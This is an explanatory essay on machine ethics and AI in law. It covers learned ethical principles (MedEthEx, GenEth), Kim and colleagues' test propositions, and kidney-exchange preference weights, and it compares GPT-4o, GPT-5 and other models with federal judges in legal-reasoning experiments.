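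Conflicts between duties are harder to repair. The driver with the bleeding passenger has a duty to stop at the sign and a duty to get help quickly. If the code contains both without exceptions, the standard system yields another contradiction. Rules can avoid the contradiction if they hold only until a stronger reason defeats them. The philosopher John Pollock's program OSCAR, which Bringsjord and colleagues discuss, gave premises strengths from 0 to 1, so that an argument from stronger premises could defeat one from weaker premises. Those strengths measure how certain a premise is, but for duties someone has to decide which matters more, and the answer may change when a small breach of one duty would prevent a grave breach of another.

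### Learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

W. D. Ross thought that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, and that each is binding unless a stronger one overrides it. He relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) uses machine learning to replace that intuition with an explicit principle.

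Anderson and colleagues began with a utilitarian theory that counts only pleasure and displeasure. For each action, their program JEREMY, named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, scores each person's pleasure or displeasure from −2 to 2, multiplies the score by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and adds up the results. An action that is very likely to please one person greatly and somewhat likely to displease another slightly scores 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 1, or 1.1. They moved on from this theory because it could justify killing one person to save five.

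Their next program, MedEthEx, deals with a single medical dilemma. A competent adult refuses a recommended treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a score for avoiding harm, for benefiting the patient and for respecting autonomy, the patient's right to decide. The scores run from −2 for a serious violation of a duty to +2 for full satisfaction.

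In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die without it. The health care worker can try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal. Trying again scores +2 for avoiding harm, +2 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, while accepting scores −2, −2 and +2. Anderson and colleagues hold that the worker should accept, because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body. The scores for accepting minus those for trying again are −4, −4 and +3. The program learned from this case and three others, and the table shows how far each duty favours the better action.

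| Reason for refusal | Better action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious objection to an antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| False rumours about a drug that only eases symptoms | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Denial of incurable cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Depression about a facial growth that surgery could remove | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

No weighted sum of the three duties can reproduce these verdicts. Let a, b and c be positive weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3c to be greater than 4a + 4b, so c must be more than a third larger than a + b. The cancer case requires 2a + 2b to be greater than 2c, so c must be smaller than a + b. The program instead learned a set of minimum differences. It ranks one action above another if the differences in its favour meet any of these conditions:

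- autonomy is at least 3;
- harm is at least −1, benefit at least −3 and autonomy at least −1;
- harm is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2;
- benefit is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

In plain English, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some preventable harm or forgo a large benefit.

The principle also applies to cases outside the training set. Suppose a patient misreads a leaflet and refuses a drug that would probably prevent a stroke. Trying again to change the patient's mind scores +2 for harm, 0 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores −2, 0 and +1. The differences in favour of trying again are +4, 0 and −2. The principle requires at least 1 for harm and at least −2 for autonomy, so the worker should try again.

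Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy give only 18 possible cases. The principle recommends accepting the refusal in 11 of them and trying again in the other seven. A person still has to supply the scores, and changing one by a single point can reverse the recommendation. If a doctor thinks that the religious patient's decision is not fully autonomous, accepting it scores +1 for autonomy instead of +2, and the program recommends trying again.

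Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, apply the method to a car that can take control from its driver. From six cases, their program GenEth learned the principle that an action is preferable if it does better at keeping the car in its lane or at preventing imminent harm to people. If a child steps into the road and the car can save her only by taking control and leaving its lane, the principle ranks each action above the other, because leaving the driver in control keeps the car in its lane and taking control saves the child. Anderson and Anderson say that more cases would refine the principle, and adding this one would expose the fault. But developers may not think of every such case before the car is on the road.

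### Are ethicists' verdicts just more data about people?

MedEthEx learned from the verdicts of ethicists, so its method seems to replace Delphi's crowdworkers with a smaller, better-educated group. The is-ought gap applies to both methods. Like Delphi, GenEth was tested by its agreement with people, and ethicists shared its judgement on 123 of 140 questions.

Training in philosophy does not seem to remove some common biases. In studies published in 2012 and 2015, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman showed moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and to other people. In one pair of dilemmas, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley, in one case by diverting it towards one person and in the other by pushing one person into its path. The order of the dilemmas affected the verdicts of philosophers, including specialists in ethics, about as much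 as other people's. In the 2012 study, the order also affected whether philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect. A bias in judgements about cases can therefore also affect the principles that philosophers draw from them.

Anderson and Anderson respond to the concern that people disagree about morality by restricting their method to cases on which ethicists agree, and say that machines should not make decisions where ethicists have no consensus. They expect agreement to be common in areas such as driving and elder care, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat each other.

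Restricting the training data to cases on which ethicists agree helps with the biases that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found. If the order of the dilemmas changes many ethicists' verdicts, ethicists who see them in different orders will disagree, and the case will be left out. The restriction does not help with a bias that all the ethicists share. Agreement also has to be checked, but MedEthEx took its verdicts from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views Anderson and colleagues describe as reflecting a general consensus.

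Ethicists can, however, give reasons that others can examine. The verdict on the antibiotic rests on the claim that competent adults should control what happens to their bodies, which a critic can dispute. A developer who accepts the claim has a reason for the verdict besides the number of ethicists who agree with it. The learned principle is also short enough for her to read and reject. But the restriction offers little guidance where there is no consensus, because a care robot that does nothing when a patient refuses food still affects what happens to him.

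### Choosing among moral theories

Someone has to choose the moral code. Bringsjord and colleagues leave this to human overseers, while Anderson and colleagues choose Ross's approach because it combines concern for consequences with concern for rights and justice. Philosophers still disagree about whether Ross's approach is better than a utilitarian or Kantian theory. Some, including William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), have therefore asked how to act without knowing which theory is true.

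Suppose a care robot learns that a patient has secretly stopped taking a drug. It can keep quiet, tell the doctor, or urge the patient to tell the doctor. The developer is 60 per cent confident in a theory that gives priority to the patient's control over her life and 40 per cent confident in one where only her welfare matters. In the table, each theory's best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0.

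| | Keep quiet | Tell the doctor | Urge the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's control (0.6) | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Welfare (0.4) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.86 |

Under one proposal, the robot follows the theory in which the developer has most confidence, and so keeps quiet. This ignores the other theory even when much more is at stake for the patient's welfare. Under another proposal, the robot chooses the option with the highest weighted total, and so urges the patient to tell the doctor, which both theories rate highly.

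The weighted total requires a common scale, but it is unclear how to compare a loss of control under one theory with a loss of welfare under another. If the welfare scores should be ten times larger, the totals become 0.6, 4.0 and 3.74, and the robot should tell the doctor. If scores have no limit, a theory that the developer considers very unlikely could determine the choice because its scores are enormous. Giving every theory the same range prevents this, but it also exaggerates the stakes under a theory on which the choice hardly matters.

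Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the developer's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, so those representing a minority theory can give way on some issues to win on the ones most important to that theory. Here they might settle on urging the patient, but the result depends on the parliament's rules. If the delegates voted without bargaining, the side with 60 per cent of the delegates would win every time.

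All these methods, except simply choosing a favourite theory, need a probability that each theory is true. A developer who took these probabilities from a survey of philosophers would have to argue that philosophers are reliable on such questions, despite the evidence that the order in which they see two dilemmas can change their answers.

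## How can one design use both?

Even a machine with settled moral principles needs facts about people to apply them. A car that must avoid causing collisions has to predict what other drivers will do, and a care robot that must respect a patient's wishes has to find out what those wishes are. A hybrid design takes its standard from principles and gets facts or weights from observing people.

In 2005 Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach sorted designs for moral machines into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. A top-down design, like the hospital robots of Bringsjord and colleagues, applies an ethical theory to each case. A bottom-up design, like Delphi, learns from examples. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes the problems with each. The builder of a top-down system has to choose a theory that many ethicists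 reject, and the theory may be too vague to program. A computer told to minimize harm might even calculate that killing all humans would minimize it in the long run. A bottom-up system may learn surface features that predict verdicts only in its training examples, and its builders may be unable to explain why it classifies an act as wrong.

Combining the two does not by itself solve these problems, because the designer still has to decide what each part does. Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz suggested using written rules to constrain what a machine learns through inverse reinforcement learning. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, largely agree, but ask what the machine should learn within those constraints. If it learns moral norms from behaviour, the is-ought gap returns. If it learns only facts, as in their own design, it needs principles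 to turn them into instructions.

### Action plans and test propositions

Kim and colleagues start from an action plan, which pairs an action with the reasons for it:

C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a)

Here a stands for the agent, C(a) for the agent's reasons and A(a) for the action. The arrow means that the agent regards the reasons as justifying the action, not that the action follows logically from them. For a driverless vehicle, the agent is the designer of the software.

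Their first principle, generalization, rests on the idea that reasons do not depend on who has them. If they justify an action for one agent, they justify it for everyone to whom they apply. An action plan is therefore ethical only if

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)).

The part that begins with ∀x means that everyone adopts the plan. C(a) means that the agent's reasons still apply, and A(a) that she acts on them. P means that all this is physically possible at once, and ◇ₐ that the agent can rationally believe it is. The agent must therefore be able to believe, without being irrational, that everyone could adopt the plan while her own reasons still apply and she carries it out.

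Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because she wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install security measures, and her plan would fail because she could no longer get away with it.

Putting a plan into the formula produces a test proposition, a claim that must be true for the plan to be ethical. Suppose a designer programs an ambulance to use its siren and lights whenever they would get it to its destination sooner, even on a routine drive back to the garage. The test proposition is that the designer can rationally believe the siren would still save time if all ambulances used theirs this way. If research shows that most drivers would start to ignore sirens, the proposition is probably false and the plan unethical.

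The principle determines which proposition must be true, and evidence about drivers shows whether it is. Nobody has to ask drivers whether overusing sirens is wrong. Even if everyone in a town approved of overusing sirens, the plan would still fail if drivers there would stop making way for them.

The designer can repair the plan by adding a reason, for example that a patient needs urgent treatment. If every ambulance used its siren only for that reason, drivers would presumably keep making way.

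Getting the evidence is harder than the example suggests. In a town where ambulances use sirens only in emergencies, researchers can't observe how drivers would react to constant sirens, and a model trained on that town's traffic has no examples of it. Researchers would have to ask drivers what they would do or study places where sirens are more common. In their 2018 paper, Kim and colleagues suggested that a poll could be a first approximation to what it is rational to believe, though they acknowledged that common opinions can be irrational.

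Their second principle, respect for autonomy, forbids a plan that the agent must rationally regard as inconsistent with another person's ethical plan, unless that person gives informed consent. The principle permits some coercion. For example, pulling a woman out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed does not violate her autonomy, because she planned to cross only if no cars were coming.

Kim and colleagues also apply this principle to a pedestrian who dashes in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Under it, the first car should brake. Failing to brake is inconsistent with any plan that requires the pedestrian to stay alive and unhurt. Braking might cause a rear-end crash, but the driver behind could still avoid one, so braking is consistent with that driver's plans.

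The third principle, utility, applies only to actions that pass the other two tests. Among these, the agent should choose one that she can rationally believe will produce at least as much total expected benefit as any other. A machine therefore could not justify stealing or killing by pointing to a greater total benefit.

### Merging into traffic

Drivers in some places consider it wrong to pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap in the traffic, while in other places this is acceptable, and drivers on the main road expect it and make room. Kim and colleagues use the utility principle to decide what a driverless car should do. They test the proposition that pulling straight out produces at least as much benefit as any permissible alternative, such as waiting.

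Whether the car should pull straight out can depend on whether other drivers expect it to. As an invented example, suppose that pulling straight out saves 20 seconds and that a crash does as much harm as 100 hours of delay. If nobody expects the manoeuvre, it might cause a crash once in 1,000 attempts. The average harm per attempt would then equal six minutes of delay, so the car should wait. If drivers do expect it, the rate might be one in 100,000 and the average harm equal to 3.6 seconds of delay, so the car should pull out.

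Local opinion matters here because it affects the risk of a crash. In both places, a car that simply copied local drivers would act the same way as one that followed the utility principle. The two designs could differ where local drivers approve of pulling straight out but the practice often injures cyclists. The copying car would still pull out, but the utility principle might require the car to wait, because it counts the cyclists' injuries however many drivers approve.

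People may also expect machines to behave differently from humans. If drivers assume a driverless car will always wait, it could be dangerous for the car to pull out even where human drivers do so safely.

### How much depends on the wording

In 2018, Kim and colleagues gave the driver different reasons for the same manoeuvre. She could enter the main road without waiting, and people in the area considered this acceptable. This plan passed the generalization test because the practice was already general and traffic still flowed. In the later version, her only reasons are that she wants to enter the main road and can do so without waiting. Where people disapprove of the manoeuvre, the 2018 plan does not apply, while the later plan applies but fails the utility test.

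In that example both versions stop the car from barging in where drivers don't expect it, but in other cases the wording changes the verdict. Suppose a driver plans to fill her tank on Tuesday nights because the petrol station is empty then. If everyone who wanted to avoid a queue came on Tuesday nights, there would be a queue, so her plan fails, although it seems harmless. If her plan is worded instead as filling up whenever the station is quiet, it passes, because other drivers could do the same at different times of the week.

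A dishonest designer could exploit this by writing a rule that allows constant sirens only for an ambulance with a particular number plate. The rule might pass, because a single noisy ambulance would hardly change how drivers react. Kim and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the most general reasons that the agent takes as justifying the action, so the number plate doesn't count unless the designer really thinks it matters. But an inspector who reads the code sees only the conditions that trigger the siren, and must find out some other way which of them the designer regards as reasons.

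The meaning of "possible" also seems to shift between examples. Braking for the pedestrian passes the autonomy test because the driver behind could avoid a collision, even if that is improbable. By the same standard, the overused siren should pass the generalization test, since drivers could physically keep making way. Rejecting the overused siren makes sense only if the designer has to consider what drivers would probably do. Someone then has to choose a probability threshold, which the principles do not provide.

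The principles are open to dispute. Kim and colleagues explain only briefly why they find them reasonable and do not claim that the list is complete. A plan that passes all three tests could therefore still be wrong. Many utilitarians would keep only the utility principle. Others would replace it, and Kim and colleagues mention the alternative of making the worst-off person as well off as possible. Replacing the utility principle could change the answer for the cyclists, because under that principle small time savings for enough drivers can outweigh the harm of a few injuries.

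The method also needs explicit rules. A rule can use a neural network's output, such as the detection of a pedestrian, as a condition. But a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no stated reasons to test. Kim and colleagues suggest that engineers could extract rules that approximate its behavior. Testing those rules would miss any case where the network doesn't follow them, and these may be the unusual cases where a moral check matters most.

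### Learning weights for kidney patients

A designer can also work in the opposite order, first learning from people how much each factor should count and then using principles to limit or correct the result. Freedman and colleagues tried a version of this for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Their software maximizes the number of transplants, but several solutions may tie. For example, suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have blood type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap with either of the others, so one of those two will miss out.

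To find out how people would break such ties, Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which attributes a kidney allocation policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Age had 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, health-related behaviour had 53 and 5, and general health had 44 and 9. They kept these three and dropped less popular ones, such as whether the patient had dependants. The instructions used age as an example, which probably increased its count.

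Another 289 people then chose between fictional patients, two at a time. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problems. From the 8,092 choices, the researchers estimated a score p for each of the eight possible patients, such that

P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

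This Bradley-Terry model is the noisy-rationality formula with p in place of exp(βV). The 30-year-old who rarely drank and was otherwise healthy scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that 1/1.236, or 81 per cent, of people would choose the first. The scores reflect how often people prefer one patient to another, and a large majority may have only a slight preference, so these scores don't imply that saving the first patient is about four times as important.

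Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their software finds the maximum number of transplants, then chooses the highest-scoring solution that achieves it, so it never gives up a transplant to favour a patient with a higher score. In simulations of five years, both the ordinary and the adapted software matched about 62 per cent of patients. The ordinary software matched all eight types at roughly that rate, while the adapted version matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest. Most of the difference was among patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. Replacing the scores with almost equal ones in the same order changed the results very little.

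This design limits the influence of people's preferences but does not correct them. Correcting them could mean, for example, reducing the weight on age after concluding that the participants had undervalued older patients. The attributes also came from a survey, so age is included because many people approved of it, and using it assumes that the public should decide which attributes matter. Leaving race out of the patient descriptions keeps the software from learning a weight for it, but Freedman and colleagues warn that subtler bias could remain. The form at St George's did not ask about race either. Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange.

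### Do people have stable weights to learn?

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people to choose between the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. The larger of its two studies analysed 52 participants. Participants departed from their own usual answer at most 1 per cent of the time when nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney, but 12 to 14 per cent of the time in controversial cases.

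Participants spent longer on the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain the changes. They changed their answers more often when a model of their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. This makes the weights harder to learn. A choice between a patient with every advantage and one with none reveals little about how a person would weigh years of life against having a dependant. Close cases reveal more, but the answers to them are less reliable.

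Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, only a little more than the 73 per cent for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the limited data in each session, since models of a simulated participant who always followed the same rules agreed only 89 per cent of the time.

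A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated cases between 6 and 20 per cent of the time. Models were worse at predicting the choices of participants who changed their answers more. Some participants considered fewer factors over time, while others varied without a clear pattern.

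A machine should perhaps follow a change of mind that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue, but a record of choices does not show which has happened. Someone who stops considering a patient's drinking may have decided that considering it is unfair, or she may just be tired of the survey. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a machine should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or neither. More data about her choices won't answer that, because the answer depends on which of her judgements deserve authority.

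Simple models may also misrepresent how people decide. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a plain weighted sum cannot express. For example, some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. To them, the difference between one year and four is irrelevant, while the difference between four and seven may decide the case, but a weighted sum treats the two differences as equal. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements.

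Goldberg had the patients' diagnoses, so he could show that weighted sums were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. Nobody has a similar record of which patients deserved a kidney, so researchers cannot show in the same way that a model improves on someone's judgement by leaving out her threshold. Models can still predict most choices, with an average accuracy of 89 per cent for individual participants in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study. But a model that reaches the right answers by a different method from the person's may be wrong about an unusual patient.

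For decisions as serious as who gets a kidney, Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking the same people the same questions on different days. They also suggest studying whether asking for explanations helps. Explanations would give a designer reasons to challenge, as well as more data to fit.

### Predicting errors in order to prevent them

People's inconsistencies are a problem for a machine that imitates people, but a machine that advises people can use knowledge of their errors to help them. *Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support* (Kennedy, 2022) outlines how to build such an adviser. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as noticing that a decision was impulsive.

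In Kennedy's example, managers want to treat employees well, but under pressure they consider only what comes up in meetings with other managers. As a result, they may change workloads or make people redundant without considering employees who were not at those meetings. The developer first simulates a manager with this bias. She then specifies how the decision ought to be made, perhaps by requiring managers to consider the consequences for vulnerable groups. Next, she builds a second simulated manager that has the same bias but checks its reasoning against this requirement and corrects it. The second program then advises the first, and in the final stage a version of the second program advises real managers. It might explain that it first made the same choice as the manager, but changed it after considering the absent employees.

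The descriptive model predicts where people will go wrong and is not used to set the standard. Kennedy warns against learning values from people's general behaviour or from social media, and wants the norms to come from a democratic, participatory process. This leaves open who takes part and what happens if they endorse something unjust. The paper is a research plan and reports no results. The assistant's generic model of bias may not fit the person it is advising. For example, a manager may have thought carefully about the absent employees and have a good reason for her choice. To find out whether the assistant helps, researchers would have to compare the decisions of managers who use it with those of similar managers who do not.

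In *Computational Ethics* (2022), Edmond Awad and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind the kidney studies, propose a broader programme to develop a computational version of Rawls's reflective equilibrium. They aim to help engineers build ethical AI and to describe human moral judgement in computational terms. A computer could check a principle against far more judgements than one person could consider. For example, it could find that a principle against age discrimination conflicts with the preference for younger kidney patients in the survey by Freedman and colleagues. Someone would still have to decide whether to revise the principle or reject the preference.

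The table separates the components of these designs, since evidence that one of them works does not show that the others do.

| Component | Question it answers | Data | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral principle | What makes an action right or wrong? | Arguments and considered judgements | Does it withstand objections and counterexamples? |
| Action plan | What will the machine do, and for what reasons? | The machine's rules and the designer's reasons | Are these the reasons that the designer takes as justifying the action? |
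| Forecast of behaviour | How would people react if everyone followed the plan? | Observation, experiments and surveys | Do people react as predicted? |
| Learned weights | How much do people think each factor should count? | Repeated choices and explanations | Do the weights predict the same people's later choices? |
| Model of human error | Where are users likely to fall short of the standard? | Studies of how people decide | Do users make fewer such errors with the assistant than without it? |

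## Is predicting a judge the same as applying the law?

Hybrid designs separate the standard for an action from the forecast of how people will react to it. This is harder in law, because people can forecast a court's ruling, but the ruling also settles, at least for the parties, what the law requires of them.

### Holmes's forecast and Hart's judge

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes told his audience to look at the law as a "bad man" would, who cares nothing for morality but wants to avoid paying damages or going to prison. Such a man needs to know what the courts will do to him. Holmes defined law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious". On this view, a duty to keep a contract is just a prediction that anyone who breaks it will have to pay, and a program that predicted every ruling correctly would contain the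 whole of the law.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this account does not work for the judge. Suppose a lease forbids "noisy animals" and a judge must decide whether a tenant may keep a parrot. A forecast of her own ruling doesn't help her, because her decision determines whether it comes true. She needs reasons from the lease and earlier cases. She could predict what an appeal court would say, as lower judges often do, but judges on the highest court have no higher court to predict.

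Hart compared a court to the scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final even when it is mistaken, but the scorer is still trying to apply the scoring rule. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer announces, it would be a different game and the scorer could never be wrong. Courts sometimes overrule an old decision because it was wrong when they made it, which is hard to explain if the law is only what courts do.

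Holmes and Hart disagree less if Holmes is answering a client and Hart is answering a judge. A client deciding whether to sue needs a forecast of the court's decision, and a lawyer who gave him only her own reading of the statute would serve him badly. The judge deciding the case needs to know what the law requires.

### Statutes as programs

Computer scientists have pursued both aims. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues translated much of a 1981 statute into rules that a computer could run. One of its provisions makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if either parent was a citizen or settled there at the time. In simplified form, the rule for a person x born at time t is:

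citizen(x) ← born in UK(x, t) ∧ t is after commencement ∧ parent(z, x) ∧ (citizen(z, t) ∨ settled(z, t)).

The arrow means "if", and commencement is the day the Act came into force, 1 January 1983. For a girl born in Leeds in 1985 to a French nurse who had settled in Britain, the program matches the girl to x and her mother to z, checks each condition and concludes that the girl is a citizen. It needs no record of past decisions, so it would derive the same conclusion even if officials had wrongly refused a thousand children like her. A program trained on those refusals would predict another refusal.

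The translation was harder where the Act draws a conclusion from a lack of evidence. It treats a newborn baby found abandoned in the country as having a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. The program therefore needs a default assumption that it can withdraw if a parent turns up. Other provisions use words such as "good character", which the Act does not define. The program has to prompt its user for a decision on these or give a conditional answer, so a person still makes the difficult judgement.

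The legal scholar Philip Leith criticized the project because he thought legal rules have no clear meaning until someone interprets them. Hart's view was less extreme. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a family car, but it may not be clear whether it covers roller skates. Logic can derive what follows from "skates are vehicles", but it cannot establish that premise. Statute programs therefore work best for rules about dates, places and family relationships.

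### Forecasts from past cases

Researchers in the other tradition train models on past rulings. Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman (2017) predicted US Supreme Court decisions from 1816 to 2015, using only information available before each decision. Their model got 70.2 per cent of case outcomes right. Over the last hundred years of that period, it beat a simple baseline by nearly 5 per cent.

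Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues (2016) reported a higher figure, 79 per cent on average, for the European Court of Human Rights. Their model used the text of the court's published judgments, with the verdict removed. But the court writes its account of the facts after it has heard the case. If a prisoner says his cell was tiny, the prison disagrees, and the prisoner wins, the judgment may describe the cell in detail and say little about the prison's version. A model can infer the verdict from that emphasis, but a lawyer advising the prisoner before the hearing has no such text.

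Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride surveyed more than 150 papers on predicting judgments and concluded in 2023 that only about 7 per cent of them actually did so. The rest mostly used material that would not exist until the court had ruled. In a 2020 study of the European court, Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling reached an average accuracy of 75 per cent, but only 58 to 68 per cent when they trained their models on earlier cases and tested them on later ones.

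They also tried predicting outcomes from the judges' surnames alone and were right 65 per cent of the time. This information may help Holmes's client decide whether to settle, but a judge cannot use it, because her name is not a reason to rule for either side. Even if a model trained on surnames predicted the court perfectly, it would contain nothing that a lawyer could use in an argument.

### GPT-4o and the war crimes appeal

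Experiments with judges can separate legal reasons from other influences better than court records can. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, and whether precedent, meaning earlier decisions on the same legal question, supported the lower court's decision or went against it. Each judge saw only one of the four versions.

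The rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Formalist judges, who decide by legal rules and precedent regardless of sympathy or other outside factors, would have been influenced only by the precedent. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

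Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and compared it with the 31 judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, which was the opposite of the result for the judges. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment had behaved like the model.

In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide as the judges did. They told it to take sympathy into account and, in another prompt, asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The January 2025 version of the paper reports "little success" with such prompts, and the revised abstract reports no success.

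The most revealing of these prompts is the request to predict what judges do, because a formalist answer is wrong if judges are not formalists. GPT-4o applied the precedent consistently but predicted the judges' decisions poorly, so it would have misled Holmes's client.

One likely cause is the training text. In an April 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, which may leave out what really influenced the judge. Spamann and Klöhn's judges fit this explanation, since their written reasons did not mention the defendant's character. A model trained on such opinions would learn how judges justify their decisions but could miss part of how they reach them. Posner and Saran also suspect that developers train models to respect the rule of law,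 but their experiment cannot separate the two causes.

The study had only about eight judges for each version of the case. Spamann and Klöhn also describe their precedent as weak, so a judge who ignored it was not necessarily defying the law. The result shows that GPT-4o and the judges responded to different things, but not which of them got the case right.

### GPT-5 and the car accident

Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, uses a case with a more definite legal answer. It repeats an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed a dispute over a car accident. The experiment had eight versions, which varied the state where the court sat, the state where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

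A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the place where the accident happened (*lex loci delicti*). This is a rule, so the judge only needs to know where the cars collided to choose the law. A court in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, a standard that requires the judge to weigh several connections. Klerman and Spamann assumed that, under this standard, the law of the state where both parties lived applied in this case. The table gives the answers they counted as following the law.

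| Court | Accident in | Both parties live in | Law to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas |

By this measure, GPT-5 followed the law every time and the judges did so in 52 per cent of cases, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, from the French technology press, also reports that the model made no errors and calls the judges' score close to a coin toss. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges showed a statistically significant preference for the sympathetic party.

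The comparison with a coin toss is misleading, because a perfectly consistent judge could also score 50 per cent. If she always applied the law of the place of the accident, whichever court she sat in, she would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case, and there could be equal numbers of each. Some of the judges seem to have done something like this. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (published by Lutzi, 2023), a summary by Klerman and Spamann, reports their surprise that judges applying the South Dakota standard tended to decide by the place of the accident. This habit cannot explain all the errors, because judges in Wyoming made some too. Klerman and Spamann also found some bias towards plaintiffs in both states.

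How much of the gap counts as error depends on how one scores the South Dakota cases. Under the standard, judges weigh connections, including the place of the accident. Scoring the parties' home state as the only lawful answer treats the standard as a rule. Posner and Saran adopt this definition for consistency with the original experiment, but they acknowledge that a judge who departs from it may be using discretion the standard gives her. This defence is much weaker in Wyoming. GPT-5 was significantly more likely than the judges to follow the law in both states, so its advantage does not depend only on the disputed South Dakota answer.

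Other language models did not all behave like GPT-5. Computertrends gives the share of decisions that followed the law under the same definition:

| Decision maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| US federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

A court that bought an "AI judge" would therefore also be buying a particular approach to law. Rizner makes the same point about contracts in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*. Models can differ on whether a contract is a promise or an option to perform or pay, and he calls choosing a model an exercise of legal judgment.

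A perfect score from GPT-5 also shows less than a perfect score from 61 judges would. Running one model many times mostly shows that it is consistent. The original experiment was public before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the model's training text could have included the expected answers, although GPT-4.1 was also released after the experiment and got half the cases wrong. The researchers also supplied the facts and a single legal question, whereas trial judges must decide which witnesses to believe.

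### Did the judges err?

The simplest reading of these results is that the judges made mistakes and GPT-5 did not. Two people with identical accidents should not have different law applied to them because they had different judges. Choice of law is a technical subject that many judges rarely handle, and these judges had less than an hour. Posner said in his lecture that they occasionally made factual or legal errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School.

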